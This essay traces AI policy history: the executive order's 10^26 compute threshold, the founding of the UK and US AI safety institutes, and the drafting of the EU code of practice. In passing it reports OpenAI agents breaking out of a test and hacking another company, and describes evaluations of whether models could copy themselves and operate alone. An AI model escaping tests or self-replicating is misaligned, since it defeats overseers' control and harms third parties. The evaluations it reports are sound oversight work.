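| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Planned a framework to encourage screening of customers. Recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy from sellers that follow it |
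| Sellers screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | Covered by the same framework, with no length specified |

The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations, usually replacing a proposed requirement with a report or encouragement. The gene synthesis provisions did not get stricter when the administration carried them out. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) described the finished framework as one that "encourages" companies to screen. On independent assessment, the order only asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to study and recommend ways to oversee models that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

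RAND's weaker proposals may have survived partly because they fit an existing law, while its stronger ones would have needed Congress to pass a new one. A president can use only the powers that the Constitution and Congress provide, and the Defense Production Act is much easier to interpret as allowing the government to collect information than to license software.

Matheny's April testimony matches section 4.2 more closely than Alstott's six recommendations do. Matheny proposed using the same statute to have companies report clusters, training runs and trained models, all of which the order covers. Alstott asked for reports on clusters but not explicitly on training runs. Matheny made his proposal six months before the order, and its combination of an old defense law with reporting on both hardware and models is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely.

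The number itself is weaker evidence of RAND's influence. Scharre reported that officials wanted a threshold that would catch future systems but not existing ones. A leaked estimate put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2×10^25 operations, and the next power of ten above that is 10^26. Anyone with that goal who wanted a round number would probably have chosen the same figure. RAND likely had a real effect on how the reporting rule worked, but the White House could easily have arrived at 10^26 on its own.

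### What 10^26 operations amount to

Chips never run at full speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In a commentary for CNAS, Fist assumes they reach 30% of their maximum speed. The order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second was then equivalent to about 50,000 leading chips. At 30%, such a cluster performs 3×10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

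Under the same assumptions, Alstott's 10,000 chips would need a little over six months and Matheny's 1,000 chips more than five years. RAND's cluster thresholds would therefore have covered many machines that were unlikely ever to train a model above the 10^26 threshold, whereas the order's covered only those that could do so in weeks. These times are optimistic, because 50,000 chips reach 10^20 operations a second only if each performs 2×10^15, which the best chips of 2023 could manage only with low-precision numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the times roughly double.

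The 39-day run uses about 46 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $93 million, or about twice that at the slower speed. Anderljung and colleagues similarly estimated the compute cost at close to $100 million or more. These compute costs exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

GPT-4's training compute was a fifth of the threshold. Scharre wrote that the compute used for large models was doubling about every ten months, and at that pace a fivefold increase takes about 23 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first model would have crossed the threshold in about February 2025. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took several times 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish these totals, so outsiders have to infer them from the number of chips and the length of training,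 and a model estimated to be close to the threshold could be on either side of it.

Developers reached the biological threshold sooner. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the order's threshold for biological models and a hundredth of the general one.

### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The order's 50,000-chip cluster could do that much training in about four days, for roughly $10 million to $20 million.

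The tenfold gap reflects different aims. The American figure was meant to exclude every existing model. The European one covered GPT-4, if the leaked estimate is right, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Under the EU rules, a developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model or change the threshold. Neither American nor European lawmakers had evidence that danger begins at a particular power of ten.

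### Revocation and reuse

Republicans objected to the order's legal basis almost at once. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI reporting but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. A lawmaker at another U.S. House hearing argued that Congress had deliberately chosen not to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies. These objections were about presidential power and would have applied equally to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27.

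In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the act to compel reports from developers. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report quarterly on training above 10^26 operations. It had not finished the rule when President Trump took office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025. Grok 3 came out four weeks later, so the federal reporting duty ended just as finished general-purpose models began to cross the threshold, although companies had already had to report planned runs. The reports were confidential, so the public cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

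By then other lawmakers had adopted the number. In an April 2024 letter, U.S. senators cited the order's reporting rule in arguing for federal oversight of catastrophic risks, and their plan also started at 10^26. One of them, Mitt Romney, had been the senior Republican at Alstott's hearing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing, and it also used 10^26 to define those systems.

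California also borrowed the order's wording, which measured compute in "integer or floating-point operations", two kinds of chip arithmetic. SB 1047 repeated the phrase in 2024 and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the phrase and dropped the cost condition. The number is now in state law in California, New York and Illinois, so no president can remove it from those laws by revoking an order. Legislators probably found it convenient that a federal rule had already used the figure and that the companies knew it.

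This is a limited success for outside organizations. Their definition of a large model outlasted the policy it was written for. But the order omitted most of what RAND wanted the developers of such models to do, such as securing them and submitting to independent checks.

### Objections to the threshold

The best-known weakness of a fixed threshold is that algorithms improve. The law-review article on compute thresholds estimated that the gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, they add up to a factor of 16 in three years, so by October 2026 a developer could match a 10^26 model from the time of the order with about 6×10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

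Supporters of thresholds anticipated this problem. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the figure automatically by formula, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. The order left updates to the Commerce Department, whose 2024 proposal kept 10^26. California left the number in its statute and told a state agency to recommend changes every year, starting in 2027. But a falling threshold would gradually bring in smaller developers, which the high figure was meant to spare.

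A stronger defense of the threshold is that regulators mainly need to see dangerous capabilities when they first appear, which will usually be in the models trained with the most compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* predicts that the most capable models will keep using vast amounts of compute even if growth slows. This argument supports using the threshold for early warning, but it doesn't address cheaper models that reach the same abilities two years later. The paper accepts that if millions of people could build such models, governments might have to concentrate on how people use them and on defending against misuse.

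Another objection became important after 2023. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and often do better with more compute for that reasoning. Training compute doesn't include this, so two models with the same training total can differ considerably in capability. Counting all training removes some of the gap, because developers use additional training to teach models to reason. SB 53 and the AI Act both count this later training.

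For the rest, the reply is that the examination a threshold triggers should test models as people will run them. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed repeating a light risk assessment every three months or so, since new prompting methods and added software can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed. But a model just under the threshold never triggers that examination, however long it reasons.

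Any general compute threshold can miss small specialized models that are dangerous. In one experiment, researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Such a system needs far fewer than 10^26 operations. The order addressed this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. Fist thought this made a lot of sense because narrow biological models were a clear way to cause great harm in the near term. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow models and recommended separate rules for them. California copied the order's general threshold but not its biological one.

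Developers can also stay below a threshold by dividing up the work. One company could publish a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, and another could continue training it. To address this, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes placing some conditions on openly releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

Within days, CNAS noticed a simpler gap in the order's rule for foreign cloud customers. The rule applied only when both the training run exceeded 10^26 operations and the cluster exceeded 10^20 operations a second. A foreign developer could avoid the report by renting half as much capacity and training for 77 days instead of 39.

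Trump's order on frontier models dropped compute as the measure of which models it covers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly bars using the section that sets out this process to create a licensing requirement.

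Testing what a model can do avoids most of the objections to counting operations. An efficient model or one that reasons for a long time would be scored on its abilities. But the test covers only cyber skills, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology. Developers can plan their compute before training, but they can't be sure then whether a model will exceed the test's threshold. And because the test is classified, outside organizations can't check where the government set the threshold or argue for a different one.

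## How outside researchers helped found the UK and US safety institutes

Around the time President Biden signed the executive order, the British and American governments each announced a safety institute. Such a body needs staff who know how to test advanced models and politicians who will keep funding it. Outside organizations could therefore influence the institutes by proposing, staffing and defending them. They did best at staffing, particularly in Britain, where the government had almost nobody who could do this testing.

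### Early proposals in Britain

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. It argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Like the compute threshold, this idea had an early public version written jointly by an outside researcher and someone at an AI developer.

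The proposals of early 2023 differed considerably. In February the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, urged the UK government to lead the development of "sovereign" general-purpose AI, meaning systems under British control. In April the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the open letter calling for a pause, published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended national AI agencies and mandatory audits.

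On April 13, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He argued that a few companies were racing to build systems they could neither understand nor control, and that governments should step in. His preferred solution, far more drastic than a testing body, was for governments to confine all work on the most powerful systems to a highly secure facility he called an "Island".

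Eleven days later the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made it responsible for speeding up the UK's own capability in these models. Safety testing was not yet a large part of its work. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described the plan as building "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT, with health care and education as likely uses. This was close to what the Tony Blair Institute had asked for in February, but had little in common with Hogarth's essay.

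By June 18, when the government named Hogarth as chair, the taskforce's main job had changed. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that it would now lead "vital AI safety research", with the same initial £100 million. The money therefore came before the safety mission, and outsiders' best claim to have originated anything is the change of mission in the eight weeks between the two announcements.

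In those weeks Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On June 13 the Tony Blair Institute proposed "Sentinel", a national laboratory to test and research advanced AI. Of the early proposals, Sentinel most resembles the institute that Britain eventually set up. But it came seven weeks after the taskforce and five days before Hogarth's appointment, by which time ministers had probably already settled the new mission.

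Nitarshan Rajkumar also pushed from inside government, after pausing a PhD to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in April 2023. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. This is fairly good evidence, because Hogarth had little reason to flatter a junior colleague at the expense of the ministers he reported to.

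Outside researchers probably helped change the taskforce's purpose, since a government that only wanted a British rival to ChatGPT would be unlikely to have picked someone who had just called for slowing down. But scientists, developers' executives and a civil servant were all giving ministers similar warnings at the time. The record doesn't show which of them made the difference, or whether any one was necessary.

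### What the developers contributed

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on May 24, 2023. On June 12 he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. By September Hogarth was describing this as a commitment to give government researchers "deep model access" so that they could evaluate models without constraint.

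Anyone can test a model after its release, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model or a version without the usual safeguards. The promise of access was voluntary, and it left open how early testers would get access and how much of a model they would see.

Accounts differ on how well the companies kept the promise. In its third progress report, early in 2024, the AI Safety Institute said it had begun testing models before their public release. That April, Politico reported that most of the big developers, with the partial exception of Google DeepMind, had still not given the institute this early access. Both can be true if the institute had started with only one or two models. The arrangement improved, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

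### Who staffed the taskforce

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth measured the taskforce's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The total rose from Rajkumar's three years to more than 50 in eleven weeks, and to 150 by the end of October, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Adding up years can make a team look more experienced than it is, because ten people with five years each are not the same as one person with fifty. Even so, the department had gone from a single specialist to a working team in a few months.

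On the day of his appointment, Hogarth publicly asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch, because he had £100 million to spend on AI safety and a global conference to prepare. Someone with no connection to the taskforce copied the appeal to a forum for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and worries a good deal about AI. The post, *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, linked to the application form. The government was recruiting from a small pool, and people in outside safety organizations made up much of it.

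Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join government, because companies offered prestige and soaring salaries. Researchers at universities and nonprofits had less to give up, which probably tilted recruitment toward them, although the taskforce hired from companies too. Its first researchers had experience at DeepMind and Microsoft as well as at the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research (a nonprofit lab) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research.

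None of the first advisory board's seven members worked for a frontier developer at the time. Two were AI researchers, Bengio and Paul Christiano. Three worked on national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, and Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping Sunak prepare the summit.

The taskforce also brought in whole organizations. Its first partners were:

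- ARC Evals, part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. It had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and operate on their own
- Redwood Research and RAND, where the British worked with Jeff Alstott, who was testifying to the US Congress that same month
- Trail of Bits, a security company, on cyberattacks
- the Collective Intelligence Project, whose two founders joined on loan to design tests of AI's effects on society
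- the Center for AI Safety, to connect the taskforce with other scientists before the summit

A later summary, techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, also lists the AI companies Advai and Faculty and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific as partners. None of these partners trained frontier models. Hogarth explained the use of outside organizations by writing that evaluations had to come from "a neutral third party", since companies would otherwise be assessing their own models.

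In practice, neutral experts were harder to find. Christiano, a board member, had led a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which was one of the first partners. Heidy Khlaaf, who ran the Trail of Bits work, had led the safety evaluation of a coding model while at OpenAI. Tech Monitor reported that Hogarth agreed to sell his AI investments. In 2023, almost everyone who knew how to test a frontier model had worked for a developer, worked with one or invested in one, so a government that excluded all these people would have had to start with beginners.

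Participants credit different people for the institute that grew out of the taskforce. Hogarth's report praises Rajkumar, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan and a team of civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes "a leading role in establishing" it to Leung, its former chief technology officer, who had earlier worked at GovAI and OpenAI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited Sunak when appearing before a committee of MPs in November 2026. Burnham's tribute carries some weight because he belongs to the rival party. These claims are fairly compatible, since Sunak decided to have a safety institute and funded it, while people from research organizations and companies built it.

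### The Bletchley summit

Sunak announced on October 26, 2023 that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. The taskforce became the institute the following week, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. It acknowledged that AI poses significant risks but did not bind the signatories to act on them.

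The taskforce's researchers opened the summit by demonstrating what current models could do. The AI Safety Institute's third report says the demonstrations were meant to ground the discussion in evidence, as was a paper on AI risks that the government had published beforehand. The demonstrations were probably the outside recruits' most important contribution to the diplomacy. A few months earlier, the department could have hired consultants to write such a paper, but it could not have tested the models itself.

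Several large developers also agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing models before and after release. The new institute's priorities were evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with other governments and researchers. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said in a post that it had more than 30 technical researchers by the end of its first year. Its research leaders were Leung, Gal, Oxford professor Chris Summerfield, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

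### The American institute and its disputed origin

In London on November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops standards and measurement methods but doesn't regulate companies.

No one has an obvious claim to have proposed the US institute. Anthropic asked Congress in April 2023 to give NIST another $15 million a year to work on measuring AI systems. In September, RAND's Alstott recommended independent checks on frontier models, but not a new institute. Sunak announced the British institute on October 26, and four days later Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines and benchmarks for testing AI. The White House may have wanted a counterpart to the British institute and had a suitable agency in NIST to house it.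 This is an inference from the dates, but it fits them better than the idea that any single organization's proposal was decisive.

Paul Winfree, a budget official in Trump's first administration, attacked the institute in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, published in National Review in late 2024. He wrote that the executive order had established the institute, but the order assigns work to NIST without mentioning an institute. The Commerce Department created one to do that work. This error does little to weaken his main point, that Congress never passed a law creating the institute. But he exaggerated when he called it a regulator, because it could not order a company to do anything.

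Winfree was also only partly right about the money. He wrote that Congress had never appropriated any funding for the institute, and that the administration had diverted $10 million from a fund for modernizing government technology. But in March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that the year's spending law would let NIST spend up to $10 million to set up the institute. Winfree also wrote that the institute appeared to benefit from $337 million taken from a rural broadband program. That is more than thirty times either of the $10 million amounts, and nothing about the institute's size suggests that it ever had that much money.

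### Paul Christiano and the objections

The US institute also hired from the outside safety community. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano its head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped invent the main method for training chatbots with human feedback, and his nonprofit had later run some of the first tests for dangerous abilities. He was also on the British board, so the two governments drew on the same few people.

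Christiano's hiring caused more trouble than any similar appointment in Britain. In March, before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The story relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how widespread the opposition was. Christiano had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which most people die, and Winfree thought someone with such views should not be shaping government policy.

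Both objections reflect a fair concern that a person who expects disaster may not read test results impartially. Publishing the methods helps, because other people can then repeat the tests. Choosing someone else would also have had a drawback, since nearly everyone else with comparable experience worked for the companies whose models the institute would be testing. The institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, a senior political appointee who had been a White House economic adviser, and Christiano supplied expertise as an outside researcher.

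In August 2024 the US institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The British agreements were also voluntary.

### The campaign for a law

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits signed a letter asking Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent in law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

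Winfree described this as the "titans" of the industry trying to choose their own regulator. He left out the advocacy group that had co-organized the letter, and the universities and nonprofits that had signed it. But he had a point about incentives. A voluntary testing body places little burden on a developer, which gains a government partner and can tell legislators that an official already examines its models. The advocates wanted something more like a first step toward stricter oversight. Developers and advocates could both sign the letter because it left open whether testing would ever become compulsory.

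Congress didn't pass the law that year, so the institute had no basis in statute when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but it survived. Kelly left in February, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

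The letter may have helped by showing the new administration that large companies valued the institute. But the administration also had its own reasons to want a testing body, such as examining Chinese models, and the Commerce Department could have kept the institute for those reasons alone. The institute's defenders also lost the argument over how to describe its purpose, since its new name left out the word "safety".

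The next serious attempt to write CAISI into law was a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which the House science committee approved unanimously on June 25, 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, whereas Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million.

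The unanimous vote suggests that the idea had broad support by then, including among Republicans. It is unclear how much of this support the outside organizations created, because the vote came soon after an AI model had shown unusual skill at finding security flaws in software. Obernolte was also working on a separate draft with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, that would combine a statute for CAISI with preemption of many state AI laws. Outside groups that want a permanent testing body might therefore have to accept the loss of state laws they fought for.

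### CAISI loses its director and its independence

The Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In September President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (TechSpot 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

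News reports agree that control of CAISSI moved toward the White House, but their sources are all anonymous, so the exact chain of command is uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited those two to help manage the center six months earlier. Former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

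By then the center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Publishing the research would help settle this disagreement, since outsiders could compare what the center found with what the government did.

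Trump's June order on frontier models makes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for the government's newest tests, including a classified test of cyber skills. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. It argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. If so, the advocates were right to ask for a statute in 2024, and the lack of one has since set them back considerably.

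### The British institute in late 2026

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a smaller change than the American one, because the institute had focused on dangerous capabilities from the start and kept its leaders and testing program.

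The British institute's funding has also held up much better than the American center's. ABC News puts the American center's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies that Britain spends around $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute now employs over a hundred technical experts.

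| Late 2026 | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| Home | Government science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with growing White House control |
| Leadership | Two directors | No permanent director since July |
| Main work | Testing models, safety research, advice on standards | Testing models, standards |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, plus the new £120 million | $10 million |
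| Own statute | None | None, though a House committee approved a bill in June |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The British institute is no stronger than the American one in the bottom two rows. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British regained access after 17 days, and that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models. On October 12 the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that testing of the latest models was under way "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

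The episode shows how much the institute still depends on the developers keeping their original promise, and on the US government letting them do so. Solving the problem seems to have taken negotiation between governments and companies, in which outside organizations had no visible part. Neither good staff nor a larger budget could have solved it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access. It could develop its free testing software, Inspect, into an industry standard and help certify private British testing firms. Other countries' institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect. These steps would spread the institute's methods even if a developer refused to cooperate, but testers would still need access to a model to test it.

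A statute is the obvious alternative to voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. Clifford was vice-chair of the taskforce's board in 2023, so someone who helped set up a neutral tester now works for a company it tests. This isn't evidence that he acted improperly in 2023, but it makes the institute's independence look more fragile than Hogarth described.

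Narayan has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The measures announced in October concern cyber defense and how to identify and report AI incidents and near misses. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the institute's help with evaluating their models, which they can decline.

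The institute does have the prime minister's attention. On November 29 its directors wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to MPs (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*) and told them that his call for global guardrails came partly from the institute and partly from conversations with developers and other leaders. Outside groups had been giving governments similar warnings since early 2023, but this one was much harder for a prime minister to dismiss as lobbying because it came from the government's own scientists.

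## How independent experts and civil society shaped the EU code of practice

The European Union gave outsiders a more direct role than Britain or the United States did by letting thirteen independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published in July 2025. The experts had to work within limits that politicians had agreed for the AI Act in 2023. Other outside organizations had been trying to influence those limits since 2021.

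### How general-purpose models came into the AI Act

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, but the proposal had no rules for a model that people could use for almost anything. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to cover such general-purpose systems too. That November Slovenia, then chairing the talks among member states, added the term to the draft, mostly to clarify that these systems were not high-risk merely because they were general. France proposed the first substantial duties for them in May 2022.

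American technology companies lobbied to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act, as shown by documents that a campaign group obtained for Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023). In April 2023, Timnit Gebru and others published a brief, backed by more than 50 experts, arguing that the Act should cover it. Gebru had criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter weeks earlier, but people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe both wanted general-purpose AI included. In June, the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of large models.

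Those duties nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a national developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both had lobbied against strict rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes a wider push against such rules by large technology companies, with support from major member states. Scientists and advocacy groups, including the Future of Life Institute, publicly opposed the three governments' plan.

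That December, negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would also have to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice would supply the details. Corporate Europe Observatory later called the agreement a severe weakening of what Parliament had wanted. But it was much stronger than self-regulation, since a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

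The Future of Life Institute asked for the rules more than a year before ChatGPT was released, but they may not have depended on its request. Once ChatGPT was in wide use, lawmakers would probably have had to deal with such models anyway, although it may have helped that the draft law already addressed them.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules, opened the drafting on September 30, 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, academics and copyright holders. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk.

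| Safety group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent designer, previously at the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge |
| Governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung, GovAI; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

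Three of these nine had already worked on the policies of 2023. Bengio and Rajkumar had done so in Britain, and Anderljung had been a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could attend working group meetings and send written comments. The first draft received 354 submissions. Model providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market, also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late.

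Independent experts are named on the title page of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), so their influence does not have to be inferred from similar wording, as RAND's influence on the executive order does. The code's main requirement is a more specific version of the safety frameworks that companies already had, as Soder and Prović point out in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). Signatories have to define levels of risk in advance, justify them, and estimate when their models will reach the next level.

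The chairs also needed the Commission and the member states to accept the code, and companies could choose not to sign it.

### How the provisions changed

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) added boxes explaining what respondents had asked for and how the chairs had reacted.

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Who got their way |
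|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Required if the provider can't show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or no qualified evaluator can be found | Mostly those who wanted it to be mandatory |
| Risks that every provider must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Google and Microsoft |
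| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days | Respondents who wanted clearer rules |
| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Providers |

Some respondents wanted stricter requirements for external evaluation than those in the first draft, and others wanted none. Providers argued that there were too few competent assessors and feared that they would in effect need approval before each release. The chairs narrowed the duty to certain cases and made clear that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations. After the third draft, Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that technology industry bodies still found the external assessments "burdensome". Company lobbyists asked the chairs to encourage such assessments without requiring them,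 since a recital in the Act mentions both internal and external testing.

The companies did not get that. The final text, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a comparable model already considered safe, apart from trivial differences. This helps with minor updates and models behind the frontier, but a company could hardly use it for its most capable model yet. The second applies when a company has searched properly, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. How much this weakens the requirement depends on how many evaluators there are.

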